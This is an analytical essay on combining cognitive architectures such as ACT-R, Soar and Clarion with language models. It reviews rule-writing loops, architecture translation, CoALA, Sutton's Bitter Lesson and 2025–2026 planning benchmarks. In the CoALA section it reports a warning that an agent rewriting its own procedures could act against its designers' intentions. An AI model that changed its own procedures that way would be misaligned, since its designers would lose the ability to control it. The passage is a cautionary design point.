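Romero and colleagues tried this with ACT-R. They told ChatGPT, in effect, that the agent should check the weather and traffic before taking a bus. In snow and heavy traffic, the agent should search only for routes with no transfers and little walking. They also gave ChatGPT one example of an ACT-R rule. It returned a rule with the right conditions and search, but it also redundantly included the preferences about transfers and walking in the goal.

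Romero and colleagues judge that the rule captures the intention correctly, but it covers only part of the instruction. It fires when a report of snow and heavy traffic is already in the retrieval buffer, so a second rule would have to fetch that report. A programmer could fix this quickly for one rule, but Romero and colleagues say it is unclear how an LLM could keep a large collection of rules consistent. They add that an LLM cannot by itself choose between competing rules and execute them, so it would still need ACT-R's engine for that.

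Yuan and colleagues ran a larger experiment with Soar on the water-jug problem, in which an agent must measure out an exact amount of water using unmarked jugs. To get 1 litre from a 3-litre and a 5-litre jug, it can fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, fill the small jug again and pour until the large one is full, which leaves 1 litre in the small jug. Soar needs five decision cycles for this solution, counting the initial state as one. They wrote 100 such problems, of which 30 were hard (more than 10 cycles even by the shortest route) and 20 used three jugs.

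NL2GenSym writes and refines Soar rules in a loop. One LLM call, the generator, writes rules from an English description of the problem, using passages of Soar documentation and examples of good rules. Soar runs the rules. A second LLM call, the critic, reads the record of the run and suggests improvements, and the generator tries again. The system keeps the best rules so far as examples for later rounds.

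Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Qwen-Max wrote a working set of rules for any of the 100 problems without an example to copy. When the researchers showed each LLM one set of hand-written rules, the success rates rose to 55% and 66%. The table compares the full loop with the hand-written rules. The cycle counts are averages, and the shortest solutions average about 8 cycles.

| Rules | Easy (25) | Medium (25) | Three jugs (20) | Hard (30) | All (100) | Average cycles |
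|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 25 | 25 | 20 | 14 | 84 | 27,019 |
| Loop with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 23 | 16 | 23 | 86 | 14.1 |
| Loop with Qwen-Max | 24 | 23 | 18 | 26 | 91 | 15.8 |

The loop solved many more of the hard problems, and its rules needed far fewer steps. On the other 70 problems, though, the hand-written rules never failed, while the loop failed on 7 with Gemini and 5 with Qwen. Hand-written rules were therefore more reliable wherever the problem was small enough for an inefficient search to finish. (The researchers counted a run as a failure after 500,000 cycles.)

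The hand-written rules were also a weak baseline for efficiency, because Yuan and colleagues left them unoptimised. One trick the loop found was to avoid returning to a state already visited, a standard technique in search that a programmer could have added by hand. The problem that prompted this trick used jugs of 7 and 9 litres, which can hold only 80 combinations of whole litres, so a short program could check them all and find the best solution. The loop cut the number of steps from thousands to about 15, which shows that it can improve on poor rules, but the experiment didn't compare it with well-optimised ones.

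Yuan and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The success rate fell by 23 percentage points without the critic, 17 without the basic documentation and 14 without the growing collection of cases. In each condition the rules also went back to taking more than a thousand times the minimum number of cycles. Feedback from running the rules and a good supply of Soar knowledge both seem essential here. The researchers had to organise Soar's documentation into 13 modules and sort example rules into 22 categories, so some of the effort of writing rules had shifted to preparing material for the LLM.

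They also conclude that good design can matter more than model size, since the smaller Gemini Flash solved 86 problems in the loop, where it could revise its rules over many rounds, while the larger Gemini Pro solved 55 without it. The result supports letting a model test and correct its work, but it gives little support to Soar in particular, since the same loop would presumably help an LLM write programs in any unfamiliar language. The models date from early 2025, and current ones may well need less help with Soar's syntax.

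Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, tested the related skill of translating an existing model between the two architectures, using a model that only counted. They made six attempts in each direction with ChatGPT, using versions 3.5 and 4o. Experts corrected the output until the model ran, kept the logic of the original and counted correctly.

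The initial syntax error rate was 67% for translations from ACT-R to Soar and 72% for those from Soar to ACT-R. ChatGPT put information into the wrong slots, broke rules into invalid fragments and sometimes invented buffers that ACT-R doesn't have. The experts replied with corrections such as "The model fails when count reaches 6. Add a termination rule." Every translation eventually worked, after an average of 2.5 rounds in one direction and 2.2 in the other.

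These rates are only a rough guide because they come from six attempts in each direction on one counting task, and both versions of ChatGPT are old by the standards of late 2026. The kinds of error are more informative. Much of what Soar does automatically, such as opening a substate at an impasse, has to be written as explicit rules in ACT-R, and an ACT-R rule that reads several buffers at once has to become a sequence of Soar operators. A program with correct syntax can therefore still model a different mental process, so a translator must understand how each architecture behaves. The experts checked for this as well as for syntax errors, and Ganeriwala and colleagues regard expert review as essential.

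### Training a language model on ACT-R's decisions

An engineer can also use an architecture to train an LLM and then leave the architecture out of the finished system. In *Cognitive LLMs*, Wu, Oltramari and colleagues (2025) built an ACT-R model of a factory manager and trained an LLM to reproduce its decisions. The main argument for this approach is cost. Earlier researchers had trained LLMs on people's choices in psychology experiments. Those data are expensive to collect, whereas an ACT-R model can produce thousands of decisions cheaply.

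The manager wants to shorten total production time while increasing defects as little as possible, and must choose between speeding up assembly and speeding up pre-assembly. The ACT-R model has 18 rules covering three strategies. The novice strategy relies on a hunch, and its trace includes the remark "assembly is always a good place to reduce time!" The intermediate strategy uses some of the production figures, and the expert strategy calculates and compares the effects on defects in each section.

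The model shifts between strategies by adjusting the utility of its rules after each decision:

U(n) = U(n−1) + α [R(n) − U(n−1)]

Here U is the rule's utility, R is the reward and α is the learning rate, which is 0.2 in the published trace. The novice rule starts with a utility of 3. After a poor result its reward is −2.2, a penalty of 2 plus 0.2 for the time since the model selected it, so its utility falls to 3 + 0.2 × (−2.2 − 3) = 1.96. The expert rule starts at 0 and rises to 0.94 after a good result earns it a reward of 4.7. Over 15 or 16 trials, the simulated managers tend to move from novice to expert.

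Wu and colleagues take this progression as evidence that the model learns as people do. However, they designed the reward scheme to produce such a progression and did not fit it to the choices of real managers. They acknowledge that the model needs more detailed human data.

They then trained Llama 2 13B, an LLM from 2023, on 2,012 of these simulated decisions, with a fifth held back for testing. The LLM reads a question in English and outputs 0 for pre-assembly or 1 for assembly. The trained LLM matched the ACT-R model's choice 65.8% of the time, compared with 48.3% for random guessing and 35.6% for Llama without the training.

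Untrained Llama scored 35.6% on a choice between two options, so reversing its answers would have given 64.4%, almost as high as the trained LLM's score. Untrained Llama apparently favoured the option that the ACT-R model tended to reject, so the seemingly large gain from training may reflect little more than a reversed preference. A baseline that always gave the more common answer would help to settle this, but Wu and colleagues used only the random guesser and untrained Llama.

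A second measure, negative log-likelihood, depends on how much probability the LLM gave to the ACT-R model's choice, and lower scores are better. The trained LLM scored 0.653, only slightly better than the 0.693 it would have scored by giving each option 50%. Its score is equivalent to giving the ACT-R model's choice a probability of about 52% every time.

Other results in the same work are also modest. When Wu and colleagues left Llama unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its internal representations, the classifier predicted the choice with 64% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 42% when the classifier had to predict both the choice and the strategy behind it, a task with six possible answers. Adding information from 240 full traces of the ACT-R model's reasoning during training reduced the prediction error only slightly.

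The journal's reviewers raised some of these concerns. One asked for a major revision, partly because the paper was repetitive and hard to follow, and questioned whether a trained LLM has any advantage over the ACT-R model that trained it. Wu and colleagues replied that ACT-R was there to instruct the LLM and was not a suitable baseline. They conceded to another reviewer that the preliminary results "show limited improvement". The journal accepted the revised paper.

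The reviewer's question still seems the right one for a factory. The ACT-R model makes the target decisions by definition, its 18 rules are readable, and the LLM reproduces only about two-thirds of its choices. The LLM can accept a question in English, but it answers with a single digit and handles only the two options it was trained on. The experiment does show that an LLM can learn some of an ACT-R model's behaviour. To find out whether that makes the LLM more human-like or a better manager, researchers would have to compare it with people or with actual factory results.

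### Borrowing the vocabulary

The loosest way to use the older architectures is to borrow their concepts without their programs or models. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) do this in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, which presents CoALA, a scheme for organising an agent around an LLM. They suggest that cognitive architectures became less popular in AI because these systems needed many hand-written rules and worked only where logic could describe the problem. An LLM eases both difficulties, so they ask which of the architectures' principles are still worth keeping.

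Sumers and colleagues base their argument on an analogy between LLMs and production rules. Early production systems rewrote strings of symbols. For instance, to divide 11 by 5, one can start with a star followed by 11 strokes and repeatedly replace the star and the next five strokes with one stroke and a star. After two replacements, two strokes stand before the star and one after it, so the answer is 2 remainder 1. An LLM also rewrites strings. Given a prompt X, it produces X followed by a continuation Y with probability P(Y | X). Asking an LLM to answer, criticise its answer and answer again is then a sequence of productions. Since cognitive architectures were built to control productions, Sumers and colleagues suggest that similar controls could turn an LLM into a capable agent.

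The analogy is useful but loose, because almost any program that turns text into text would fit it. It also leaves out the fact that Soar reaches an impasse when none of its rules applies, whereas an LLM produces a continuation for any prompt. The LLM may write that it doesn't know, but it isn't guaranteed to do so when it should. An agent built on an LLM therefore lacks Soar's automatic signal of missing knowledge, and its harness has to supply a substitute, such as a test of the answer.

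CoALA divides an agent into memories, actions and a decision cycle. Working memory is a data structure that persists across LLM calls. Long-term memory can be episodic, semantic or procedural, and procedural memory includes both the agent's code and the LLM's weights. External actions affect the outside world, for instance by moving a robot, sending a message or opening a website. The three kinds of internal action affect the agent's own memories. Retrieval copies information from long-term to working memory, reasoning uses the LLM to update working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. In each decision cycle, the agent retrieves and reasons to propose actions, evaluates them, then selects and executes one.

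Sumers and colleagues illustrate this with a shopping assistant. Its semantic memory lists the items for sale, and its episodic memory holds each customer's past purchases and conversations. When a customer asks for something, the assistant recalls earlier purchases to guess what they want, searches the stock, and checks whether the results are likely to satisfy the customer before showing them. After the conversation, it saves a summary to its episodic memory. It can only read the stock list and its own code, because it should not change either.

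They used the same categories to compare five agents, all published in 2022 or 2023.

| Agent | What it does | Long-term memory it can write to | Internal actions | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | Controls a kitchen robot | None | None | Evaluates a fixed list of 551 skills |
| ReAct | Uses websites, Wikipedia and text games | None | Reasoning | Proposes one action |
| Voyager | Plays Minecraft | Procedural | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | Proposes one action |
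| Generative Agents | Simulates characters in a game world | Episodic and semantic | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | Proposes one action |
| Tree of Thoughts | Solves puzzles and writes | None | Reasoning | Proposes, evaluates and selects |

None of the five agents both wrote to a long-term memory and weighed several proposals before acting. This gap would have been hard to see without a shared vocabulary, because each paper uses its own terms.

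CoALA keeps little of the psychology, however. In ACT-R, semantic memory is part of a theory that predicts how long a person takes to recall a fact, whereas in CoALA it could be a copy of Wikipedia. Sumers and colleagues use control to decide whether Wikipedia belongs to the agent's memory or its surroundings. The live site is part of the surroundings because other people can change it, while an offline copy that only the agent can edit could count as memory. This rule is sensible for engineering, but it isn't based on how people remember, so new findings about human episodic memory would not require changes to CoALA.

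Sumers and colleagues propose the CoALA framework but don't test it experimentally. They cite results from the agents they survey, such as Voyager, which plays Minecraft. Voyager saves code for each skill that works, such as crafting a sword, and reuses it in larger skills. Its developers compared it with versions lacking this library and with other agents, and found that the library improved performance. This is good evidence for letting an agent accumulate working code, at least in Minecraft, but weaker evidence for cognitive architectures, because programmers have long kept such libraries.

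CoALA advises adding ordinary code to an LLM agent sparingly, for general methods that make up for the LLM's weaknesses, such as searching a tree of possible moves. Code is readable but brittle in situations its author did not expect, whereas an LLM is flexible but hard to interpret. Sumers and colleagues also warn that letting an agent rewrite its own procedures is much riskier than letting it store events and facts, since a rewrite can introduce bugs or let the agent act against its designers' intentions. Soar routinely writes new rules for itself, so this part of its design needs more care when an LLM writes the rules.

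Some of Soar's developers similarly look for designs that recur across AI architectures from before the transformer (the type of neural network behind today's LLMs), then check whether LLM agents have them. Where a recurring design is missing, they expect to find a weakness in the agents and a promising subject for research. One candidate is Soar's full sequence from impasse to new rule, which Fan and Lan found in none of their systems. A missing design might have recurred because intelligent systems need it, or because the older systems shared limitations that LLMs don't have.

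*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) departs further from Newell's original programme. It recommends many templates for agents, each taken from a cognitive model or an established algorithm. It opposes the search for a single best design because cognitive science and AI have already matched many kinds of problem with suitable methods. An engineer who only wants an agent that answers questions or solves puzzles does not need to explain a whole mind, which was Newell's aim, so a collection of partial models may be more useful than a unified one.

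The same work also argues against leaving the design of agents to LLMs, because this could mean losing interpretable designs and extensive existing knowledge about which designs perform better. This argument assumes that the existing knowledge is still better than what an automatic search would find, which many AI researchers would dispute.

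## The argument that general learning makes designed structure unnecessary

Researchers who doubt that AI needs designs taken from psychology often appeal to a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that, across seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have ended up far ahead of methods that rely on human knowledge. Sutton describes a recurring pattern in which researchers build what they know into a system and it improves at first. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who used more computation for search (trying out many possibilities) and learning (improving through data or practice). Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers prefer to build in human knowledge.

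### Chess, Go and speech

Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied instead on special hardware and a very deep search through possible moves. According to Sutton, the disappointed researchers replied that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played chess. But playing more like a person had not made their own programs stronger.

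The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. Researchers first put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge of the game, and Sutton judges that this work proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search at scale. The successful programs also played against themselves to learn a value function, an estimate of how good each position is. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said AlphaZero improved on its predecessor AlphaGo because it used no human knowledge and learned only from experience.

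His speech example is a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, of phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and of the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a sequence of unseen states and estimate from recordings how likely each state is to follow another. These statistical methods won. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and much more data.

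Sutton's explanation is partly that researchers who spend time building in knowledge have less time for general methods and grow attached to the approach they have invested in. He also argues that human knowledge tends to complicate a program, which makes it less able to use extra computation.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that general methods gain more from added computing power than designed structure does. Suppose that hand-built knowledge lets one program do as much as a general program with ten times the computing power. If the power available for a given budget doubles every two years, the general program will reach the specialised program's present level in under seven years. By then the specialised program will have better hardware too, and it will fall behind only if it gains less from that hardware. Whether designed structure lasts therefore depends on whether it becomes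 more or less useful as computing power grows.

### Structure around a language model

Applied to LLMs, the argument is that any structure added to make up for a weak model becomes useless when the model improves, and harmful if it stops the better model from working in its own way. An engineer might write a harness that makes an LLM divide every task into five steps, because the LLM loses track on long tasks. A stronger model may be able to solve a task in two steps, but the harness will still make it take five. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) warns agent developers to consider where the model might "eat your stack", meaning take over the work of the software around it. Experiments that measure what harnesses add can test this prediction.

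In January 2024, Sun cited prompts that lead an LLM through a problem step by step as a sign that explicit processes must guide the model. Reasoning models have since learned to write out such steps without a special prompt, which weakens this evidence.

Training may produce some of the symbolic level as well. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that intermediate symbolic representations have emerged inside LLMs. If these are good enough for strict reasoning, a designer has less reason to add symbols by hand.

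### Why cognitive architectures stayed small

Critics can also point to the record of the cognitive architectures themselves. When *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* appeared in 2016, these systems still mostly handled one small task at a time. In *The Knowledge Level in Cognitive Architectures* (2017), Lieto, Lebiere and Oltramari, themselves researchers in the field, examined Soar, ACT-R, Clarion and LIDA and called such systems "general structures without a general content". Modellers usually wrote the knowledge for a single domain, or the agent learned it for a single task. Soar's developers had acknowledged the problem, but Lieto and colleagues found no published progress on it and no attempt to give Clarion broad knowledge.

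This made the architectures hard to judge even as theories of the mind. A model that adds single digits needs about a hundred facts, and almost any procedure will find the right one among so few. Its success is therefore poor evidence that the same way of retrieving facts would work with the enormous and varied stock that a person draws on.

Some researchers tried to enlarge ACT-R's store of knowledge. Between 2010 and 2012, a DARPA project connected ACT-R to several large databases of words and concepts, but included only the knowledge of events needed to recognise actions in video. Others linked ACT-R to DBpedia, a structured version of Wikipedia, and to Cyc, which contains more than 230,000 concepts.

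Lieto and colleagues argue that size was only half of the problem. Databases like Cyc mostly define a concept by conditions that all its members meet. That works for a triangle, which is a polygon with three sides, but it works badly for everyday concepts, which people often recognise by their likeness to a typical case or a remembered one. An animal that has fur, barks and wags its tail is probably a dog, though a dog need not bark. A penguin looks little like a typical bird, but someone who already knows one penguin will easily classify another as a bird.

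The field's interests also kept its models small. Lieto, Kennedy and colleagues write in *Higher-level Constraints of the CMC* that researchers systematically played down knowledge and concentrated on mechanisms. This suited people testing theories of the mind, since a laboratory task that needs only a few facts gives clean data to compare with a model. Language was also an obstacle. Before LLMs, as Sun recalls, giving an architecture the ability to converse seemed a huge undertaking, and most of the work would have seemed irrelevant to the research.

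This history supports Sutton's argument as it applies to knowledge. Training on text gave LLMs even the loose knowledge of what is typical that Cyc lacks. The remedies that Lieto and colleagues discussed in 2017, however, were all based on the view that the neural level was irrelevant to the problem, and were meant to provide more abstract and transparent representations.

But the history doesn't show that fixed mechanisms, such as Soar's decision cycle or Clarion's two levels, would fail if given learned knowledge to work on. The old architectures never had such knowledge, and Sun proposes to supply it.

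### Two readings of the lesson

How far the bitter lesson counts against Sun depends on how strongly one reads it. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "hard" reading from a "soft" one. On the hard reading, scale is all you need, so every designed part around an LLM is wasted effort in the long run. On the soft reading, approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to those that rely on computation. Researchers should then prefer methods that learn, but a designed part may still be worth including if it helps a system learn or use more computation. Rogers doubts that many researchers in her field, language processing, seriously hold the hard reading.

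Sutton's statements fit the weak version of the argument. He writes that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but that in practice they tend to. He asks researchers to build in general methods of discovery and leave out what people have already discovered. Sutton agreed when Patel suggested that hand-tuning works but scales much worse than computation. He also described the lesson as an observation about one seventy-year period that need not hold for the next seventy years.

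Recent chess programs show the difference between the readings. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* compares Leela, which started with only the rules and learned from an enormous number of games, with Stockfish, a conventional program with a very efficient search. Stockfish's hand-written method of judging positions held it back until its developers replaced that method with a trained network hundreds of times smaller than the best Leela network. Stockfish then overtook Leela.

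This is strong evidence against the view that the larger network always wins. It is much weaker evidence against Sutton's advice, because the developers removed the human judgement of positions and kept search, one of Sutton's two general methods. They also did not model the search on how people play. Stockfish therefore shows that engineering around a learned network can improve results, but not that the engineering should follow psychology.

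Sutton does not regard LLMs as the best example of his lesson either. He told Patel that they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make LLMs one more knowledge-based approach that lost. When Patel proposed that LLMs could be the starting point for learning from experience, Sutton answered that this is possible in principle, but that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it. The leading systems of late 2026 still start from LLMs, so his forecast has not come true so far. Even so, anyone who cites Sutton against cognitive architectures and in favour of LLMs leaves out his argument against LLMs.

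### Human knowledge in the text and in the network

Rogers takes the point about human knowledge further than Sutton does. In chess or Go, a program can generate any number of games, choose which situations to practise, and get information of uniform quality. But people have to write text before a model can learn from it, and its quality depends on their motives. Artificial text doesn't remove this dependence on human writers. An LLM can generate thousands of summaries to teach another model what a summary looks like, but the facts in them still come from people.

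Rogers describes how developers also use "data ablations" to select training data that improves scores on tests chosen in advance. She compares this with older AI, saying that programmers once wrote hundreds of patterns by hand and developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern.

Rogers's argument refutes the strong reading for language, because computation without human text would not have produced an LLM. The success of LLMs is therefore not purely a success of computation over human knowledge. Her argument is weaker for mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test can mark a model's attempts, so practice is more like playing a game. But she notes that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks current reinforcement learning takes more knowledge engineering than the initial training on text.

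Rogers's reply does not refute the advice to prefer methods that learn. An LLM learns from what people wrote about cooking, law and many other subjects, and no researcher has to decide how to organise that knowledge. Cyc's builders had to make that decision, and so do people who write Soar rules. Rogers wants new learning methods that reward people for contributing good knowledge, and does not propose a return to hand-written rules.

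In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) finds human design in the networks themselves. The most celebrated image-recognition systems of the time were convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image and so recognise a cat in the corner as readily as one in the centre. Brooks points out that people designed this feature, and that a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn it.

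He also describes a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and see them as red in almost any light. Developers could try to teach a network this ability with a vast set of labelled pictures, but Brooks calls this "sleight of hand", since it only shifts the human work to labelling the pictures.

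Brooks refutes any claim that successful AI needs no human design, but Sutton did not quite make that claim. He mentions in his essay that modern vision networks keep convolution and some related assumptions. Convolution also fits the weak reading well, because it makes learning more efficient without describing any particular object. Networks with fewer built-in assumptions about images have since matched convolutional ones when trained on enough pictures, as Sutton would have predicted.

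Brooks's argument about energy and money is harder to dismiss. He notes that a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and that many of the networks of 2019 were too expensive for any but very large companies to train. Sutton's lesson concerns the long run, but engineers have budgets and deadlines, so an inexpensive piece of designed structure can be worth adding now even if a better model makes it unnecessary in three years.

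### Sun's middle position

Sun favours combining built-in structure with learning. In January 2024 he described a debate between people who think that more data alone will fix LLMs and people who would add other methods. He sided with the second group, provided that evidence about the human mind strictly guides what they add. Clarion has its subsystems, their two levels and its drives built in, and it learns most of the rest. In an earlier description of Clarion, which Lieto and colleagues reproduce, Sun required it to learn continuously from experience, whether or not it starts with knowledge of the domain.

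Philosophers have a similar argument about people. Rationalists hold that humans are born with domain-specific abilities that experience triggers, while empiricists hold that humans learn mainly from data. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) points out that both sides accept some innate apparatus and differ over how much. Sutton also accepts some built-in structure, since the agent he described to Patel has four designed parts: a policy for choosing actions, a value function, a perception component that works out the current situation, and a model of what each action will lead to. Clarion's action networks learn by Q-learning, one of a family of methods that Sutton pioneered. He and Sun disagree about how much structure to fix in advance and whether psychology should decide that.

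On the second point, Sutton warns against building "how we think we think" into AI systems. Sun can fairly reply that Clarion rests on experiments, which are better evidence than a researcher's impressions of their own mind. But a program based on an accurate theory of how grandmasters choose their moves would presumably not have beaten deep search in 1997 either.

Sun answers the strong reading only by denying it, but his position is compatible with the weak one because Clarion learns. His position is less secure where he compares Clarion with further training. He writes that his approach achieves outcomes similar to those instruction tuning (training an LLM on examples of following instructions) would eventually achieve, but takes less time and adapts at once to new situations. This comes close to conceding that Sutton is right in the long run. The speed advantage is real when circumstances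 change overnight, as when a shop lowers its refund limit and someone edits one rule. But an ordinary LLM can also read the new limit in its prompt, so the rule needs some other advantage, such as being certain to apply.

Sutton's cases concern performance, so they don't affect Sun's argument that people need to understand and control a system. Under the weak reading, a useful test of performance would be to compare Clarion with a simpler agent, once with both using a weak LLM and once with both using a strong one. If Clarion's lead shrank with the stronger LLM, its structure would be the temporary kind that Sutton describes. If the lead held or grew, the structure would be helping the system to use what it had learned.

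## Does strict reasoning need a separate symbolic part?

As part of his case for a symbolic level, Sun argues that LLMs supply intuition but that reasoning strictly by rules needs a separate symbolic component. In a proof, for example, each line must follow from earlier lines, whatever the lines are about. Thought is also systematic, in that anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can think that the cat chased the dog. In October 2024 Sun wrote that LLMs had these abilities only to a limited extent.

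Models have improved a lot since then. If a network with no symbolic component proves hard theorems and finds long plans, weak reasoning is no longer a reason to add one, although there may be other reasons.

### The evidence of 2022 and 2023

The argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises, as replacing roses with dogs makes clear. People often accept such arguments because they already believe the conclusion, and Dasgupta and colleagues found that content had a similar effect on the language model they tested.

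Saparov and He tested LLMs on short formal proofs in the same year. The models were good at single steps, but when several valid steps were available, they tended to pick one and did not go back to try the others if it led nowhere. A theorem prover backtracks automatically.

GPT-4's planning looked just as weak in Bubeck and colleagues' assessment. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) recounts Valmeekam and colleagues' argument that LLMs recall roughly similar plans instead of working out what each action changes.

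Knowles, Witbrock and colleagues (2023), in *A Proposal for a Language Model Based Cognitive Architecture*, attributed LLMs' weaknesses to the way they produce text. An LLM adds one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and cannot take it back, so its answer is like a thought that pops into someone's head. They proposed surrounding LLMs with working memory and modules for thoughts and actions, but had not yet built the system. They conceded that a network could in principle do as well without slow thinking if it made the right choices early and accurately enough.

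### How engineers train a reasoning model

Engineers found a way to get slow thinking out of the same kind of network. They give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code with tests. The model writes several attempts, each with its working, and the program rewards the correct ones. In simplified form, training then changes the model's weights in the direction

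Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log P(attempt i)

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the average reward and P is the probability that the model gives to that attempt. Suppose that two attempts out of eight are correct, and that a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The model becomes more likely to write working like that in the two successes.

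In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model this way without any human-written worked solutions. Its score on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from about 16% to over 70%. Its working also grew longer, and it began to re-examine its own steps, though nobody had programmed it to backtrack. It can't delete a token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and try another.

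This training uses a checking program that isn't part of the finished model. Whether the program counts as a symbolic component depends on what one wants to explain. Pupils also learn from marked homework, but few people would call the teacher part of a pupil's mind.

### The collapse on long puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple challenged the idea that such models reason in a general way. They tested the models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise in steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

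In its reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks (31 moves) and began to fail at about eight (255 moves). The accuracy of all five reasoning models fell to almost zero on each puzzle beyond some size. Near that size they also wrote shorter reasoning, though they were usually well below their token limit. The most damaging result for the models was that they failed at about the same size even when the prompt contained the full algorithm and they only had to carry it out.

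Critics soon found faults in the tests. In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also present. Shojaee and colleagues had included puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions, and it reliably succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four. But the unsolvable puzzles do not explain every failure, because Claude had also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

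Another objection was that some solutions were too long to write out. With 15 disks, a limit of 64,000 tokens would leave fewer than two tokens for each of the 32,767 moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that leading models did very well with 15 disks when the prompt asked for a program that prints the solution. The objection is fair for 15 disks but not for eight. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time and still saw it fail from around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in conversation did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly.

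Rare errors may account for much of the collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will finish eight disks in about 77% of attempts and ten disks in about 36%. At 99% per move, it will finish eight disks in only about 8% of attempts. The score can therefore fall sharply without any sudden change in the model. A constant error rate can't explain all of the results, however, because Claude's first error sometimes came earlier on a larger puzzle than on a smaller one.

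The dispute supports Sun on one point. A production system such as Soar would carry out the algorithm without error for any number of moves, which the networks of early 2025 could not do. However, the same networks could write a correct program to carry it out. An agent that can run its own programs therefore has a symbolic component whenever it needs one, and nobody has to model that component on the human mind.

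In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini alone solved 73% of a set of Tower of Hanoi problems, while a system in which LLM agents restated the problems in a formal planning language solved 91%. Both failed on constraint satisfaction problems, such as drawing up a timetable that meets a long list of conditions.

### Planning tests in 2026

Planning has the advantage that a program can check every answer. The tester describes a small world in a formal language, stating, for instance, that a truck can drive only between connected cities. The task is to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Classical planners are symbolic programs that search for such sequences, and researchers have refined them for decades.

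For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight of these worlds. The paper's current version includes models from 2026. The LLMs had no tools, and each planner had 30 minutes per task. In a second round, the researchers replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a planner.

| System | Type | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with scrambled names |
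|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | LLM | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning model | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reasoning model | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | Classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Like the test with roses and dogs, the scrambled round shows how far a model depends on what the words mean. DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% of its successes and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%. So content still has an effect in the best model tested, but the effect is now small.

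Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised a famous puzzle despite the random names, so memory may have helped. But in the four of eight worlds it never recognised, it solved 134 scrambled tasks, compared with 141 ordinary ones.

The planners still have clear advantages. They run on a single processor core, often finishing in seconds, while an LLM needs a large cluster. They did much better in two of the worlds and are still well ahead at finding the shortest plan. They are also sound, meaning they never return an invalid plan. An LLM may return an invalid plan that looks right, and Corrêa and colleagues needed a separate program to identify the 245 valid plans among Gemini's answers.

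Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked at plan length in a world of stacked blocks. The task is to dig certain target blocks out of their towers and build a new tower from them. Moving a block takes two actions, so the shortest plan has

2 × (the number of blocks lying on top of each target, added up) + 2 × (the number of targets − 1)

actions. If three targets lie under 3, 1 and 4 blocks, that makes 2 × 8 + 2 × 2 = 20. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 targets, whereas LAMA ran into trouble at about 25. The model's working suggests that it simulated the moves one after another.

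Bohnet and colleagues report valid plans for about 58% of the problems in this series and shortest plans for 21%, which doesn't fit their description of the model as either finding the shortest plan or failing. When two targets were in the same tower, the figure for shortest plans fell to 10%. The series also suits a simple method (uncover each target, then stack), whereas a planner like LAMA searches without being given a method. So the result is poor evidence that Gemini is the better planner in general, but it does show a network carrying out a strict procedure over hundreds of steps.

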